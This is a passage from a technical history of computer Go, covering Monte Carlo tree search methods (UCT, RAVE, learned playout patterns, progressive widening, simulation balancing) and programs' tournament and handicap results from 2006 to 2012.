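Unlike a slot machine's odds, which are fixed, a move's win rate drifts as the program finds better replies further down the tree. In the threat example, it drifted from 79% towards 20%. Kocsis and Szepesvári's main contribution was to prove that the method still works despite this drift. Their proof starts from the end of the game. At the last move the odds are fixed, so the known results for UCB1 apply, and the average settles on the value of the best move. If the averages settle for all positions with a given number of moves left, they also settle for positions with one more move left, and so on back to the root.

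They proved the theorem for planning problems with a limited number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1. After N playouts, the error in the root's expected value is at most of order (log N)/N, and the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as a power of N. Gelly and Silver state the same result for two-player games, where the values converge to those of perfect play by both sides. Plain Monte Carlo Go has no such guarantee, since its averages converge to the result of random play.

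The theorem does not guarantee fast convergence. In the bound on the probability of a wrong move, the power of N is proportional to (Δ/36)², where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best moves. If Δ is 0.1, this factor is about 0.000008, so the bound barely shrinks over any number of playouts a computer could run. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review article, notes that convergence may take a very long time and requires a large enough c. Programmers chose c to win games, regardless of this condition.

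The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Kocsis and Szepesvári generated random game trees in which every move had a random value and the sum of the values decided the winner, roughly as the final count does in Go. They compared UCT with plain Monte Carlo and alpha-beta search on trees with two moves per position and 20 levels, and on trees with eight moves per position and eight levels. They averaged each measurement over 200 trees, with 200 runs on each.

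Plain Monte Carlo kept choosing the wrong move in a substantial share of cases, however long it ran. UCT's error fell to zero after roughly b^(d/2) playouts in a tree with b moves per position and d levels, about the number of positions alpha-beta needed to examine. With eight moves and eight levels, that is 8⁴, or about 4,000 playouts, in a tree of almost 17 million games. UCT was sometimes faster than alpha-beta if some errors were acceptable. These trees are tiny compared with Go's, and no program could run b^(d/2) playouts even on a 9×9 board.

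Coulom raised a different objection in 2006, before UCT became popular. The slot-machine theory minimises the gambler's losses along the way, but a Go program loses nothing by playing a bad move in a simulated game, as long as it ends up choosing a good one. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, later argued from theory and experiments that UCT is therefore unlikely to be the best rule for choosing a single move. This is hard to dispute at the root. Coulom argued that deeper in the tree the aim is to value each position accurately, and that the best replies should get most of the playouts because the value depends mainly on them. UCT does this, although it was designed for another purpose.

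### Crazy Stone in 2006

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) describes the version of the method that Coulom developed for his 9×9 program, Crazy Stone, which did not use the UCT rule. Crazy Stone recorded the average score of the playouts after each move and how widely the scores varied, then gave each move playouts roughly in proportion to the probability that it was better than the current favourite. A move that trailed the favourite by one standard error (the combined uncertainty of the two averages) received about 18% as many playouts as the favourite, and one that trailed by two received about 3%.

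A small extra term kept every move's chance above zero. Coulom made this term larger for moves that threaten an immediate capture, because their value may only appear after a follow-up move. Positions with fewer than 81 playouts, one for each point on the board, had too little data for the formula, so the program chose moves there by the same simple random rules as in its playouts. These rules strongly favoured captures and escapes from capture.

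Most of the paper concerns the fourth step, backing up. An average over all playouts counts the poor replies that the program tried while looking for good ones, so it underestimates the position for the player to move. In the threat example, White's true winning chance was 80%, but after 1,000 playouts White's average was 43%. Taking the value of the best-looking move instead overestimates the position, which is the fault that had spoiled Bouzy and Helmstetter's two-move search.

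Coulom measured both errors. He ran long searches on 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone had played against itself, and compared each method's estimate after a given number of playouts with a reference value from a search twice as long. The table gives the average error in points. "Blend" is his formula, which mixes the average with the value of the move with the most playouts.

| Playouts | Average of all playouts | Value of the best move | Blend |
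|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 | +37.0 | −1.4 |
| 512 | −5.8 | +12.7 | −1.7 |
| 2,048 | −3.2 | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| 8,192 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 32,768 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 262,144 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Averages were too low at every search size, while the best move's value was far too high in small searches and nearly right in large ones. When errors in both directions are counted, the average was more accurate than the best move's value up to about 32,000 playouts, and most positions in a tree receive far fewer. Coulom's blend was the most accurate throughout, but the comparison favours it because he took the reference values from longer searches that used the same blend.

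Later programs did not need the blend. Gelly and Silver report that the plain average was the most robust choice in Go and other games. They do not say why, but the error matters less if it affects all the compared moves similarly. Crazy Stone averaged scores in points in 2006, but programmers later switched to counting only wins and losses. In Bouzy's tests, a program that counted wins beat one that averaged scores in 65% of games.

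Crazy Stone won a KGS tournament for programs playing 9×9 Go, ahead of eight others including GNU Go. Coulom attributed the win largely to luck, as the tournament had only six rounds, and ran 100-game matches to measure the program's strength better. The last column shows each result as an Elo difference, calculated with the usual formula.

| Opponent | Crazy Stone's time per game | Games won by Crazy Stone | Elo difference |
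|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo 2005 | 5 minutes | 61% | +78 |
| GNU Go 3.6 | 4 minutes | 25% | −191 |
| GNU Go 3.6 | 8 minutes | 32% | −131 |
| GNU Go 3.6 | 16 minutes | 36% | −100 |

Indigo had 8 minutes per game. By 2005 it combined random playouts with a search three moves deep and used Go knowledge to choose candidate moves. It won 28% of its games against GNU Go. Coulom took his program's win over Indigo as good evidence for his way of growing the tree, though the two programs also differed in their playouts.

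GNU Go was still clearly stronger. It used only about 22 seconds per game, and Crazy Stone lost almost two thirds of the games even with more than 40 times as much time. Coulom concluded that Crazy Stone's strength scaled well with computing time. The results support this, but the sample is small. He reports margins of four to five percentage points as 95% confidence intervals, but for 100 games they correspond to one standard error, so the true intervals are about twice as wide. The rise in Crazy Stone's win rate from 25% to 36% could therefore be partly luck.

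Most of Crazy Stone's losses came from tactics that required long, exact sequences. These included ladders, in which one side threatens capture with every move, often across the whole board, and long semeais, or capturing races. A single wrong move loses the fight, so random playouts usually misjudge these positions, and the tree did not reach far enough to correct the error. GNU Go's specialised searches solved such problems easily. Crazy Stone's wins came from better judgement of the whole board.

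### Why the method suited Go

With random games, a program no longer has to judge in the middle of the game which groups are alive. Neither side may fill its own eyes, so a playout continues until the board holds almost nothing but stones and single-point eyes. By then the players have captured most of the dead stones, and the program only has to count. Rare exceptions include seki, where two groups live side by side because neither player can safely attack the other. Gobble did not recognise seki and often filled the shared liberties.

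The playouts replace the evaluation function, the formula that scores an unfinished position. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) note in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that Monte Carlo tree search is now common in other games too, particularly those without a reliable evaluation function. The method also plays on the whole board, so the program never has to divide it into local fights.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* suggests that Monte Carlo tree search works best when the average result of the playouts gives some indication of a position's true value at every stage of the search. In Go it usually does. A connected group with many liberties survives most random games, and a weak group surrounded by strong enemy stones usually dies. The tree then has to correct only the cases where random play is misleading, such as ladders and semeais.

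Monte Carlo tree search also benefits from extra time more steadily than older programs did. Alpha-beta search gains little until it finishes its next level, which takes very long on the full board. In Monte Carlo tree search, every playout updates the tree immediately, so the program can stop at any moment and use everything it has computed. Bouzy found that a program running 200,000 playouts per move won 60% of games against the same program running 100,000, and that a second doubling won 58%. More time can still make an individual decision worse, because the search may abandon a good move after some misleading playouts. On average, though, longer searches played better, and programmers could benefit from a faster computer without adding any knowledge of Go.

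### The problem of the full board

None of Coulom's 2006 results came from the full 19×19 board. In his conclusion he wrote that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable" at that size. He suggested searching over larger tactical goals instead, such as capturing a particular block, and pointed to work by Cazenave and Helmstetter, two members of the Paris group. In *Combining Tactical Search and Monte-Carlo in the Game of Go* (2005), they had improved a plain Monte Carlo program by about 50 points per game on 9×9 by giving it the results of tactical searches.

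Coulom had good reason for doubt. Trying every reply to every first move once takes about 6,500 playouts on an empty 9×9 board and about 130,000 on an empty 19×19 board. In 2006, Crazy Stone ran 17,000 playouts per second on 9×9, so it could do this in less than half a second. At 5,000 playouts per second, the 19×19 speed in Coulom's 2009 slides, the same task takes 26 seconds, and each pair of moves still has only one noisy result. UCT must also try every legal move in a position once before it can favor any of them, and on 19×19 most positions in the tree would never get that many playouts.

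In his 2007 slides, Coulom describes tree search with almost no Go knowledge beyond the ban on filling eyes and a rule for saving threatened stones. He reports that on KGS it played at about 10 kyu on 9×9 boards and about 30 kyu, the level of a complete beginner, on 19×19.

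## What made the method work on the full board

Tree search with nearly random playouts could compete with GNU Go on the 9×9 board, but not on the full board. Coulom reported in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007) that a version of Crazy Stone using this method won 38% of its 9×9 games against GNU Go 3.6 and none of 192 games on 19×19. With two additions and the same thinking time, it won 37.5% on 19×19.

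Between 2006 and 2010, other programmers found more additions that made the playouts more realistic or helped the search decide which moves to try first. The Elo gains below are calculated from win rates with the usual formula, except where a source gives them.

### Too many moves, too few playouts

Crazy Stone ran about 3,700 playouts per second from an empty 19×19 board. With 32 minutes for 125 moves, it could run about 57,000 playouts per move, less than half of the 130,000 needed to try every reply to every first move once. So at nearly every position below the root, UCT was still trying moves for the first time and had no basis for preferring one to another.

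Each playout is also less informative on the full board, where a game is about five times as long as on the 9×9 board. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) note in *MoGo* that playouts judge a position less precisely when more moves remain. Their slides describe MoGo, which in July 2006 became the first Go program to use UCT.

MoGo's first remedy was "first-play urgency", which replaces UCT's infinite bonus for untried moves with a constant. If a tried move scores higher than the constant, the program plays it again instead of trying a new one. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (2007), Wang and Gelly tested several constants on 9×9 with 70,000 playouts per move. MoGo won 37.5% of its games against GNU Go 3.6 with a constant of 1.4, 45% with 1.0 and 36% with 0.8. The gain was about 50 Elo, according to the slides.

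On larger boards MoGo also searched only the moves around one group and the enemy stones close to it. This left fewer than 50 moves to consider in the opening and let the tree grow seven or eight moves deep, but the search no longer covered the whole board. On 13×13, again with 70,000 playouts, this restriction raised the win rate against GNU Go from 27% to 56%, or about 215 Elo.

First-play urgency lets the program stop trying new moves but does not help it choose which moves to try first. RAVE and learned patterns later made that choice better, and the strong programs dropped first-play urgency.

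### Playouts that answer the last move

MoGo's larger improvement was in the playouts. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*, first described the change. For each move in a playout, the program goes down a short list:

1. If the opponent's last move left a block with a single liberty, which Go players call atari, save the block if possible.
2. Otherwise, check the eight points around the last move. If any of them fits a pattern, play one of those at random.
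3. Otherwise, capture stones if possible.
4. Otherwise, play a random legal move.

Each pattern covers only 3×3 points, with the candidate move in the middle. The patterns describe a few common local moves, such as a cut, which separates two enemy blocks, and a hane, which bends around an enemy stone.

These rules leave fewer threats unanswered. In the previous section's example, a random opponent found the one saving reply one time in 50. If the threat is an atari and the block has only one way to escape, MoGo's first rule selects that move every time.

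The table gives MoGo's win rates against GNU Go on 9×9. The first two rows come from *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007), and the third from Wang and Gelly.

| Playouts per move | GNU Go version | Random playouts | MoGo's rules | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.7.10, level 8 | 1.8% | 23.9% | about 490 |
| 5,000 | 3.7.10, level 0 | 8.9% | 48.6% | about 395 |
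| 70,000 | 3.6 | 41.2% | 80% | about 300 |

The rules slowed MoGo from 6,000 to 4,300 playouts per second, a small loss compared with these gains. The developers achieved the gains by trial and error. According to the MoGo slides, successive versions of the playouts won 65% of their games in August 2006, 70.5% in September, 77.5% in October and 81% in November. Testing one version over 800 games took 80 hours.

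Wang and Gelly attribute most of the gain to playing near the previous move. When they let the playouts use the same patterns anywhere on the board, the evaluations became less accurate. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller (2013) removed one rule at a time from the playouts of Fuego, an open-source program with a similar list of rules. They tested it on 9×9 with 5,000 playouts per move. Without the rule for saving blocks in atari, Fuego won only 18% of games against its normal version, and without the patterns it won 26%. Removing the general capturing rule made no measurable difference.

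Other programs soon copied the approach. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) reports that all strong programs used playouts of this kind. GNU Go's manual lists an approximation of MoGo's patterns as an option for the program's Monte Carlo mode.

### RAVE

In ordinary tree search, each playout through a position gives information only about the move the program chose there. If Black has 300 legal moves, 100 playouts give one result each for 100 of them and none for the other 200. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which Gelly and Silver introduced in their 2007 paper, gets information about many moves from each playout. A move's RAVE value in a position is the win rate of all playouts through that position in which the player whose turn it was made that move, either immediately or later. A playout fills most of the board, so each player plays on nearly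 half of the points, and 100 playouts give each move about 40 or 50 results.

Brügmann's Gobble had already used this shortcut, but RAVE applies it separately to each position in the tree. In a 2011 example from Gelly and Silver, Black tries move *a* immediately in two playouts and loses both, so another move has a higher ordinary win rate. But Black plays *a* at some point in five playouts and wins three of them, so *a* has the higher RAVE value.

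This works because many good points in Go stay good while the players move elsewhere. It often fails in close fights, where one nearby move can make another pointless or essential. A distant stone can matter too, for example if it lies in the path of a ladder. The program therefore relies on RAVE at first and gradually switches to the ordinary average. If Q is a move's ordinary win rate and R its RAVE value, the program uses

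(1 − β)·Q + β·R, with β = √(k / (3N + k)),

where N is the number of playouts through the position and k is a constant. When N equals k, the two estimates have equal weight. With k = 1,000, the weight β is 1 at the start, 0.88 after 100 playouts, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. Suppose that after 100 playouts a move has lost its only direct trial but won 30 of the 50 playouts that include it later. Its blended value is 0.12 × 0 + 0.88 × 0.6, or about 0.53, so the search will probably come back to it. By its ordinary win rate alone, it would be worth 0.

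On 9×9 with 3,000 playouts per move, RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 24% to 60%, or about 275 Elo. Gelly and Silver varied k, the number of playouts at which RAVE and the ordinary average get equal weight. The win rate was above 50% for every k they tried and highest when k was 1,000 or more, so RAVE was more reliable than the ordinary average until a position had had a thousand or more playouts.

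Their 2011 paper derives a better weight. It treats the ordinary win rate as unbiased but noisy. In an even position its variance after n playouts is 1/(4n). The RAVE value has the smaller variance 1/(4m), because it uses m results, but it also has a systematic error b. The expected squared error of the blend is

(1 − β)²/(4n) + β²·(1/(4m) + b²),

and the β that makes this smallest is

β = m / (n + m + 4nmb²).

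The error b remains however large m becomes. If b were 0.1, even an unlimited number of RAVE results would carry only as much weight as 25 direct playouts. The derivation assumes that the two estimates are independent, which is false because both use the same playouts. The formula still gained MoGo 80 Elo on 9×9 and more than 100 on 19×19.

RAVE also made UCT's bonus for uncertainty unnecessary. MoGo played best with c, the constant that scales the bonus, set to zero, probably because a neglected move still collects RAVE results whenever a playout includes it. Rimmel and colleagues report that c was very small or zero in programs with RAVE. These programs largely or entirely dropped the term that the proof of convergence depends on. Gelly and Silver could test only tens of thousands of playouts per move, and suspect that the bonus might help again with millions.

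### Starting values from prior knowledge

RAVE has no data on a position before its first playouts, and most positions in a tree receive very few. Gelly and Silver therefore gave each move in a new position a starting record of imaginary playouts. A move given 50 imaginary playouts and a value of 0.8 counts as having won 40 of 50. Real results gradually outweigh this record, so a wrong guess delays a good move but doesn't rule it out permanently.

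They compared four sources for the starting value:

- 0.5 for every move, on the assumption that most positions are close.
- The move's value two turns earlier, when the same player was to move.
- A value from MoGo's playout rules: 1 for a move that fits a good pattern, 0 for a bad pattern and 0.5 otherwise.
- A formula that another program, RLGO, had learned by playing against itself. It adds up weights for every small shape on the board, up to 3×3 points.

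RLGO's formula was the best. With a weight of 50 imaginary playouts, it raised MoGo's win rate on 9×9 from 60% to 69%, or about 65 Elo, at 3,000 playouts per move. The 2007 release of MoGo, however, used improved hand-written values.

### Move patterns learned from strong players

Coulom took his patterns from human games instead of writing them by hand. He used 652 games played by strong players on KGS in January 2006, about 132,000 moves. In his model, each move is a set of features, such as the shape of the surrounding stones, the distance from the previous move and whether the move captures anything. Each feature has a strength, and a move's strength is the product of its features' strengths. The chance that a strong player chooses a move is its strength divided by the total strength of all legal moves.

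Coulom gives the example of a move that rescues a block from atari (strength 11.37), lies on the second line from the edge (1.49), is close to the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and is in an area that neither side clearly controls (1.41). The move's strength is the product of these numbers, about 209. If the strengths of all other legal moves added up to 300, the model would give this move a 41% chance of being played.

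The learning program starts with every feature's strength at 1. For each feature, it compares how often strong players chose moves with that feature to how often the current strengths predict they would. If players chose such moves 300 times and the prediction was 200, the program multiplies the feature's strength by 1.5. It repeats this for all features until the strengths barely change, which took about an hour of computing. The learned strengths agree with basic Go sense. Capturing stones next to a block that has just come under attack has a strength of about 31, while putting one's own stones in atari has a strength of 0.06.

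In 551 later games, the model's first choice matched the move played 34.9% of the time. A program that always played that first choice was still what Coulom calls a "terribly weak Go player", making some good-looking moves but also huge blunders.

Crazy Stone used the patterns in both the playouts and the tree. Playouts have to be fast, so there it used only the simplest features and chose moves at random in proportion to their strength. In the tree, it used the full set of features to rank the moves.

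### Widening the search gradually

The ranking let Crazy Stone start with a few moves and add others later, a method Coulom called progressive widening. Chaslot and others developed a similar method independently. On the full board, the program picks moves by its playout rules for a position's first 361 playouts, then considers only the best-ranked moves. It adds the second move after 40 playouts, the third after 96 and the fourth after 174, with each wait 1.4 times as long as the one before. After 10,000 playouts the search considers 14 moves, and after a million only 28, out of up to 361.

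The table shows Coulom's matches against GNU Go 3.6, which played at level 10 on 9×9 and at level 8 on 19×19. Each row covers 170 games on 9×9 or 192 on 19×19.

| Board | Minutes per game | Patterns in playouts | Widening | Crazy Stone's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 1.5 | no | no | 38.2% |
| 9×9 | 1.5 | yes | no | 68.2% |
| 9×9 | 1.5 | yes | yes | 90.6% |
| 19×19 | 32 | no | no | 0% |
| 19×19 | 32 | yes | no | 0% |
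| 19×19 | 32 | yes | yes | 37.5% |
| 19×19 | 128 | yes | yes | 57.1% |

On 9×9, the patterns gained about 215 Elo and widening another 260. On 19×19, widening gained much more. Without it, the program won none of 192 games, so its true win rate was very probably below about 1.5%, and widening probably gained at least 600 Elo. Coulom's 2007 slides also report a large gain in games against people on KGS, where the version with patterns and widening ranked 2 kyu and the version without them about 30 kyu.

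Both versions scored zero because they were too weak for the test, so those results leave open whether the patterns also improved the playouts on 19×19. Huang, Coulom and Lin later tested the program Erica on 19×19 in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (2010), with 1,000 playouts per move against GNU Go 3.8 at its weakest level. Erica won 8.2% of 500 games with random playouts and 42% with playouts that used pattern strengths learned by Coulom's method, a gain of about 365 Elo. Erica already had RAVE and used patterns in its tree, so better playouts helped a great deal on the full board once the tree search was selective enough.

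### Expert rules in the tree and the playouts

By 2009, MoGo combined all these sources in one formula. Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues (2009), in *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give each move the score

α·Q + β·R + (γ + C / log(2 + n))·H,

where Q is the move's win rate, R its RAVE value, n its number of playouts and H a value from Go knowledge. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Go knowledge dominates at first, then RAVE, and finally the real results. The term with the constant C lets Go knowledge fade more slowly. It adds 1.44C·H for an untried move, 0.22C·H after 100 playouts and 0.11C·H after 10,000.

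H combines learned patterns with hand-written rules. On 19×19, the rules favour moves on the third line from the edge and moves that connect two blocks when the opponent threatens to cut them. They discourage moves on the first line and the "empty triangle", an inefficient clump of three stones. MoGo with these rules won 63.9% of its games against the version without them, a gain of about 100 Elo.

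The learned patterns were harder to use. With 3,000 playouts per move for both sides, MoGo with the patterns won 56% of its games against the version without them. With two seconds per move it won only 50.9%, because matching the patterns left less time for playouts. After the other weights were retuned, MoGo won 55.2% against the untuned version, and with the C term added it won about 62% against the retuned one.

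Chaslot and colleagues also changed MoGo's playouts. The table gives the new version's win rate against the old one.

| Change to the playouts | Playouts per move | 9×9 | 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes play in a large empty area | 10,000 | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| Sometimes play in a large empty area | 100,000 | 55.2% | 73.7% |
| Sometimes play in a large empty area | 200,000 | 55.0% | 78.4% |
| Play the centre of an enclosed three-point space | 100,000 | 55.6% | 53.2% |
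| Sometimes connect instead of moving into atari | 20,000 on 9×9, 50,000 on 19×19 | 52.7% | 54.7% |

The first change made the playouts more varied by playing in empty areas. Early in the game, MoGo's patterns had few stones to match, so the playouts kept placing stones next to the last move and all looked alike. With 200,000 playouts, the change added about 225 Elo on 19×19 but only 35 on 9×9, where there is less empty space. With 10,000 playouts, it made no difference on 19×19. Rimmel and colleagues call the rule controversial because few other programs had tried it and it can weaken play when time is short.

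All these results come from MoGo playing against itself, which can overstate or understate an improvement. The rule for three-point spaces fixed a mistake in judging whether a group could make two eyes. Chaslot and colleagues write that this weakness almost never appeared in self-play until human opponents found it, because both versions made the same mistake. The rule may therefore have helped more against people than the 53% indicates.

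### Why stronger playouts can make a program weaker

In 2007, Gelly and Silver tested whether playouts with better moves give better evaluations. They made a playout policy, a rule for choosing playout moves, from RLGO's formula. With little or no randomness added, this policy won more than 90% of its games in direct play against MoGo's playout rules.

They then put the learned policy into the full program, with the amount of randomness that gave the most accurate evaluations. On 9×9 with 5,000 playouts per move, the program won 9.4% of its games against GNU Go at level 0, compared with 8.9% using purely random playouts and 48.6% using MoGo's rules. The learned policy ran at only 150 playouts per second, but this does not explain its low win rate because every version had the same number of playouts.

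A policy that plays well can still produce inaccurate evaluations if it makes bigger mistakes for one side than for the other. Silver and Tesauro's *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* (2009) illustrates this with an artificial 100-move game that starts out even. In one version, the two players lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 points per move. Over 50 moves each, the second player loses 5 points more than the first, so the average playout result is off by 5 points. In the other version, both players lose an average of 0.5 points per move. They are much weaker, but their mistakes cancel out on average, so the average playout result is correctly even.

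Silver and Tesauro call a policy balanced if its mistakes cancel out in this way. On very small boards, they trained some policies to play strong moves and others to be balanced. They rated each policy in Elo, with random play at 0, both on its own and inside a simple Monte Carlo search without a tree.

| Playout policy | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
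| Random moves | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Trained to copy good moves | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Trained to win games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |

On both boards, the policy trained to win played best on its own, but the search was more than 200 Elo stronger when it used the policy trained for balance.

Balance is hard to measure directly. Fernando and Müller counted the blunders in Fuego's playouts, meaning mistakes that reversed the result of the game. Removing the rule for saving blocks in atari lowered the share of playout moves that were blunders from 3.0% to 2.1%. It also raised the share of games with an even number of blunders, which leaves the original winner ahead. Yet the whole program was far weaker without the rule. Each count came from only 100 games, and the playouts started from an empty board, where the positions differ from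 those at the edge of a search tree. The average number of points lost per move predicted the program's strength somewhat better.

### Tuning playouts for balance in a full program

Huang and colleagues applied Silver and Tesauro's method to Erica on the 9×9 board. They took 5,000 positions from Erica's games against itself and had the program evaluate each one with 100,000 playouts. The learning program then ran 500 short playouts from a position, compared their average result with the 100,000-playout evaluation, and adjusted the pattern strengths to bring the two closer. The training therefore needed no human games or stronger program.

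With 3,000 playouts per move against Fuego, Erica won 6.8% of games with random playouts, 68.9% with strengths learned from human games and 77.9% with balanced strengths. The gain from balancing is about 80 Elo. Part of it may be luck, because the 77.9% is among the best results from many training runs with different settings, but most runs with the better settings reached 73% or more. Against GNU Go with 300 playouts per move, Erica won 59.3% with learned strengths and 62.6% with balanced ones, a difference that could be chance.

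Capturing stones to save a block that has just come under attack has a strength of 32 when learned from human games and 151 when tuned for balance. Strong players sometimes delay the capture to make a more urgent move elsewhere. A playout cannot follow up such a plan correctly, so it gives a better estimate of the position if it captures immediately.

Balancing did not help on 19×19. Against GNU Go, with 1,000 playouts per move, Erica won 33.2% of games with the balanced strengths and 42% with those learned from human games. Huang and colleagues had trained the balanced strengths on 9×9, where a reply next to the last move matters less. When they multiplied the strength of such replies by 4.46, the ratio of the two boards' areas, the win rate rose to 41.2%. Training on the full board might make balancing work, but evaluating 19×19 positions takes much more computation, and they doubted that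 balancing could learn opening patterns there.

### How much came from search and how much from Go knowledge

Gelly and Silver's 2007 measurements give a rough estimate of how much each change improved play on 9×9. Each row adds one change to the row above. All versions used 3,000 playouts per move.

| MoGo on 9×9 | Wins against GNU Go | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 1.8% | |
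| with MoGo's playout rules | 23.9% | about 490 |
| with RAVE | 60.5% | about 275 |
| with RLGO's starting values | 69% | about 65 |

Go knowledge in the playouts gave more than half of the total gain. RAVE, which makes better use of the same playouts and uses almost no Go knowledge, gave a third. These shares depend on the order in which the improvements are added, since their effects partly overlap. Rimmel and colleagues report that the weight of RAVE in MoGo had to be reduced on 19×19 after learned patterns were added, and that MoGo played best on 9×9 without those patterns.

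On 9×9, computing time could replace much of the Go knowledge in the playouts. Wang and Gelly's MoGo with random playouts won 26% of its games against GNU Go at 5 seconds per move and 51.5% at 60 seconds, a gain of about 190 Elo for twelve times the thinking time. At that rate, MoGo's playout rules added as much strength as several further doublings of speed. On 19×19, random playouts and plain tree search were so far behind that no computer of the time was fast enough to close the gap.

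The largest measured gain on the full board came from widening, which needed both search and Go knowledge. Widening limits the search to a few moves. It helps most if good moves are among them, and Coulom's ranking of moves came from human games. Rimmel and colleagues cite a result that widening can help even with a random ranking, though that result is not specific to Go. Search lost every game when it had no Go knowledge, but Coulom's patterns also blundered when used without search.

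The new programs also acquired and used Go knowledge differently from the older ones. Fotland had spent ten years on the rules and patterns that Many Faces used to judge who was ahead. Coulom's program learned its patterns in an hour and used them only to suggest moves, which the playouts could then test. Some of the knowledge did not come from people. RLGO learned its formula from its own games, Erica tuned its playouts to its own long searches, and the MoGo team found that patterns chosen by an automatic search worked nearly as well as the hand-written ones.

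Hand-written knowledge still helped on the full board. Rimmel and colleagues found that expert rules helped whether or not a program already had RAVE and learned patterns, and concluded that learned patterns miss much of experts' tactical knowledge. Of the four leading programs they compared in 2009, Zen and Many Faces had the most expert knowledge. Zen, whose author had hand-coded many playout rules, was ranked 2 dan on KGS when they wrote.

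## The record from 2006 to 2012

Monte Carlo tree search programs came to dominate tournaments between programs within about two years. Their progress against people was less even. Several times, a program beat a professional at a smaller handicap than any program had before, but programs then lost most of their next games at that handicap.

### How the method spread

At the Computer Olympiad in Turin in May 2006, Crazy Stone won the 9×9 event but came fifth of six on the full board, where GNU Go won. From 2007 on, tree-search programs won on both boards. The table uses the list of tournaments on computer-go.info and shows the number of entrants in brackets.

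| Olympiad | 19×19 winner | 9×9 winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, Turin | GNU Go (6) | Crazy Stone (11) |
| 2007, Amsterdam | MoGo (8) | Steenvreter (10) |
| 2008, Beijing | Many Faces (13) | Many Faces (18) |
| 2009, Pamplona | Zen (6) | Fuego (9) |
| 2010, Kanazawa | Erica (8) | MyGoFriend (14) |
| 2011, Tilburg | Zen (8) | Zen (7) |

MoGo came first of eight programs in a slow full-board tournament on KGS in December 2006. Programs with older designs still won some tournaments in 2007. GNU Go won both full-board divisions of a KGS tournament in September, and HandTalk won the Chinese championship in October.

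The UEC Cup in Tokyo in December 2007 attracted 27 programs, and four of the top five used Monte Carlo methods, as Coulom reported in *Crazy Stone wins First UEC Cup*. Crazy Stone won, MoGo came third and GGMC Go fifth. Aya, which Hiroshi Yamashita had rewritten to use Monte Carlo methods, came fourth. The runner-up, Katsunari, did not use them. In the final it held all four corners, but Crazy Stone killed its group in the centre. GNU Go took part outside the ranking and won four of its five games, losing only to Crazy Stone. After the tournament Crazy Stone lost an even game to Hiroshi Sagawa, an amateur 5 dan.

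Other programs followed quickly:

- Leela won its first KGS tournament, on 13×13, in November 2007.
- Many Faces, Fotland's knowledge-based program of the 1980s and 1990s, was a Monte Carlo program by the time it won both Olympiad titles in 2008.
- Fuego, from Müller's group in Alberta, came fourth on both boards at its first Olympiad in 2008. A year later it won on 9×9 and came second on 19×19, as Müller reported in *Fuego at the Computer Olympiad in Pamplona 2009* (2009).
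- Zen, written by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, won the full-board title in 2009 on its first appearance.
- Pachi shared first place with Many Faces in a slow KGS tournament in February 2011.

Wedd notes on computer-go.info that from 2008 all the leading programs used Monte Carlo techniques.

The Monte Carlo programs' lead over GNU Go was still small on ordinary computers in the summer of 2008. Seven programs met at the US Go Congress in Portland that August, all running on machines in a university laboratory. GNU Go won 11 of its 12 games, Many Faces 10 and Leela 9. It was GNU Go's last tournament win in Wedd's list. MoGo and Crazy Stone did not enter, and one program ran at half speed because its laptop was not plugged in.

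### Handicap games against professionals

No program beat a professional in an even game on the full board in these years. The table shows how the handicaps shrank and includes the main losses. Most of it comes from computer-go.info. A "p" marks a professional rank.

| Date | Program | Hardware | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | MoGo | 256 cores for part of the game | Catalin Taranu 5p | 9 stones | lost |
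| August 2008 | MoGo | 800 cores | Myungwan Kim 8p | 9 | won |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | Kaori Aoba 4p | 8 | won |
| September 2008 | MoGo | 800 cores | Myungwan Kim 8p | 7 | lost 2 of 2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | Kaori Aoba 4p | 7 | won |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 640 cores | Chun-Hsun Chou 9p | 7 | won 1 of 4 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 640 cores | Li-Chen Chien 1p | 6 | won 1 of 2 |
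| August 2009 | Many Faces, MoGo, Zen | 32, 640 and 8 cores | Chun-Hsun Chou 9p | 7 | lost 3 of 3 |
| November 2009 | Zen | not given | Kaori Aoba 4p | 6 | lost |
| July 2010 | Zen | not given | Ping-Chiang Chou 4p | 6 | won |
| November 2010 | Zen | PC cluster | Kaori Aoba 4p | 6 | won |
| June 2011 | Fuego, Many Faces, MoGoTW, Zen | 12 to 720 cores | four professionals, 4p to 9p | 6 | won 2 of 8 |
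| August 2011 | Zen | 26 cores | Kozo Hayashi 6p | 5 | won |
| March 2012 | Zen | four PCs | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 5 | won |
| March 2012 | Zen | four PCs | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 4 | won |
| June 2012 | Zen | not given | Joanne Missingham 6p | 4 | lost |
| June 2012 | Zen | not given | Chun-Hsun Chou 9p | 4 | won |
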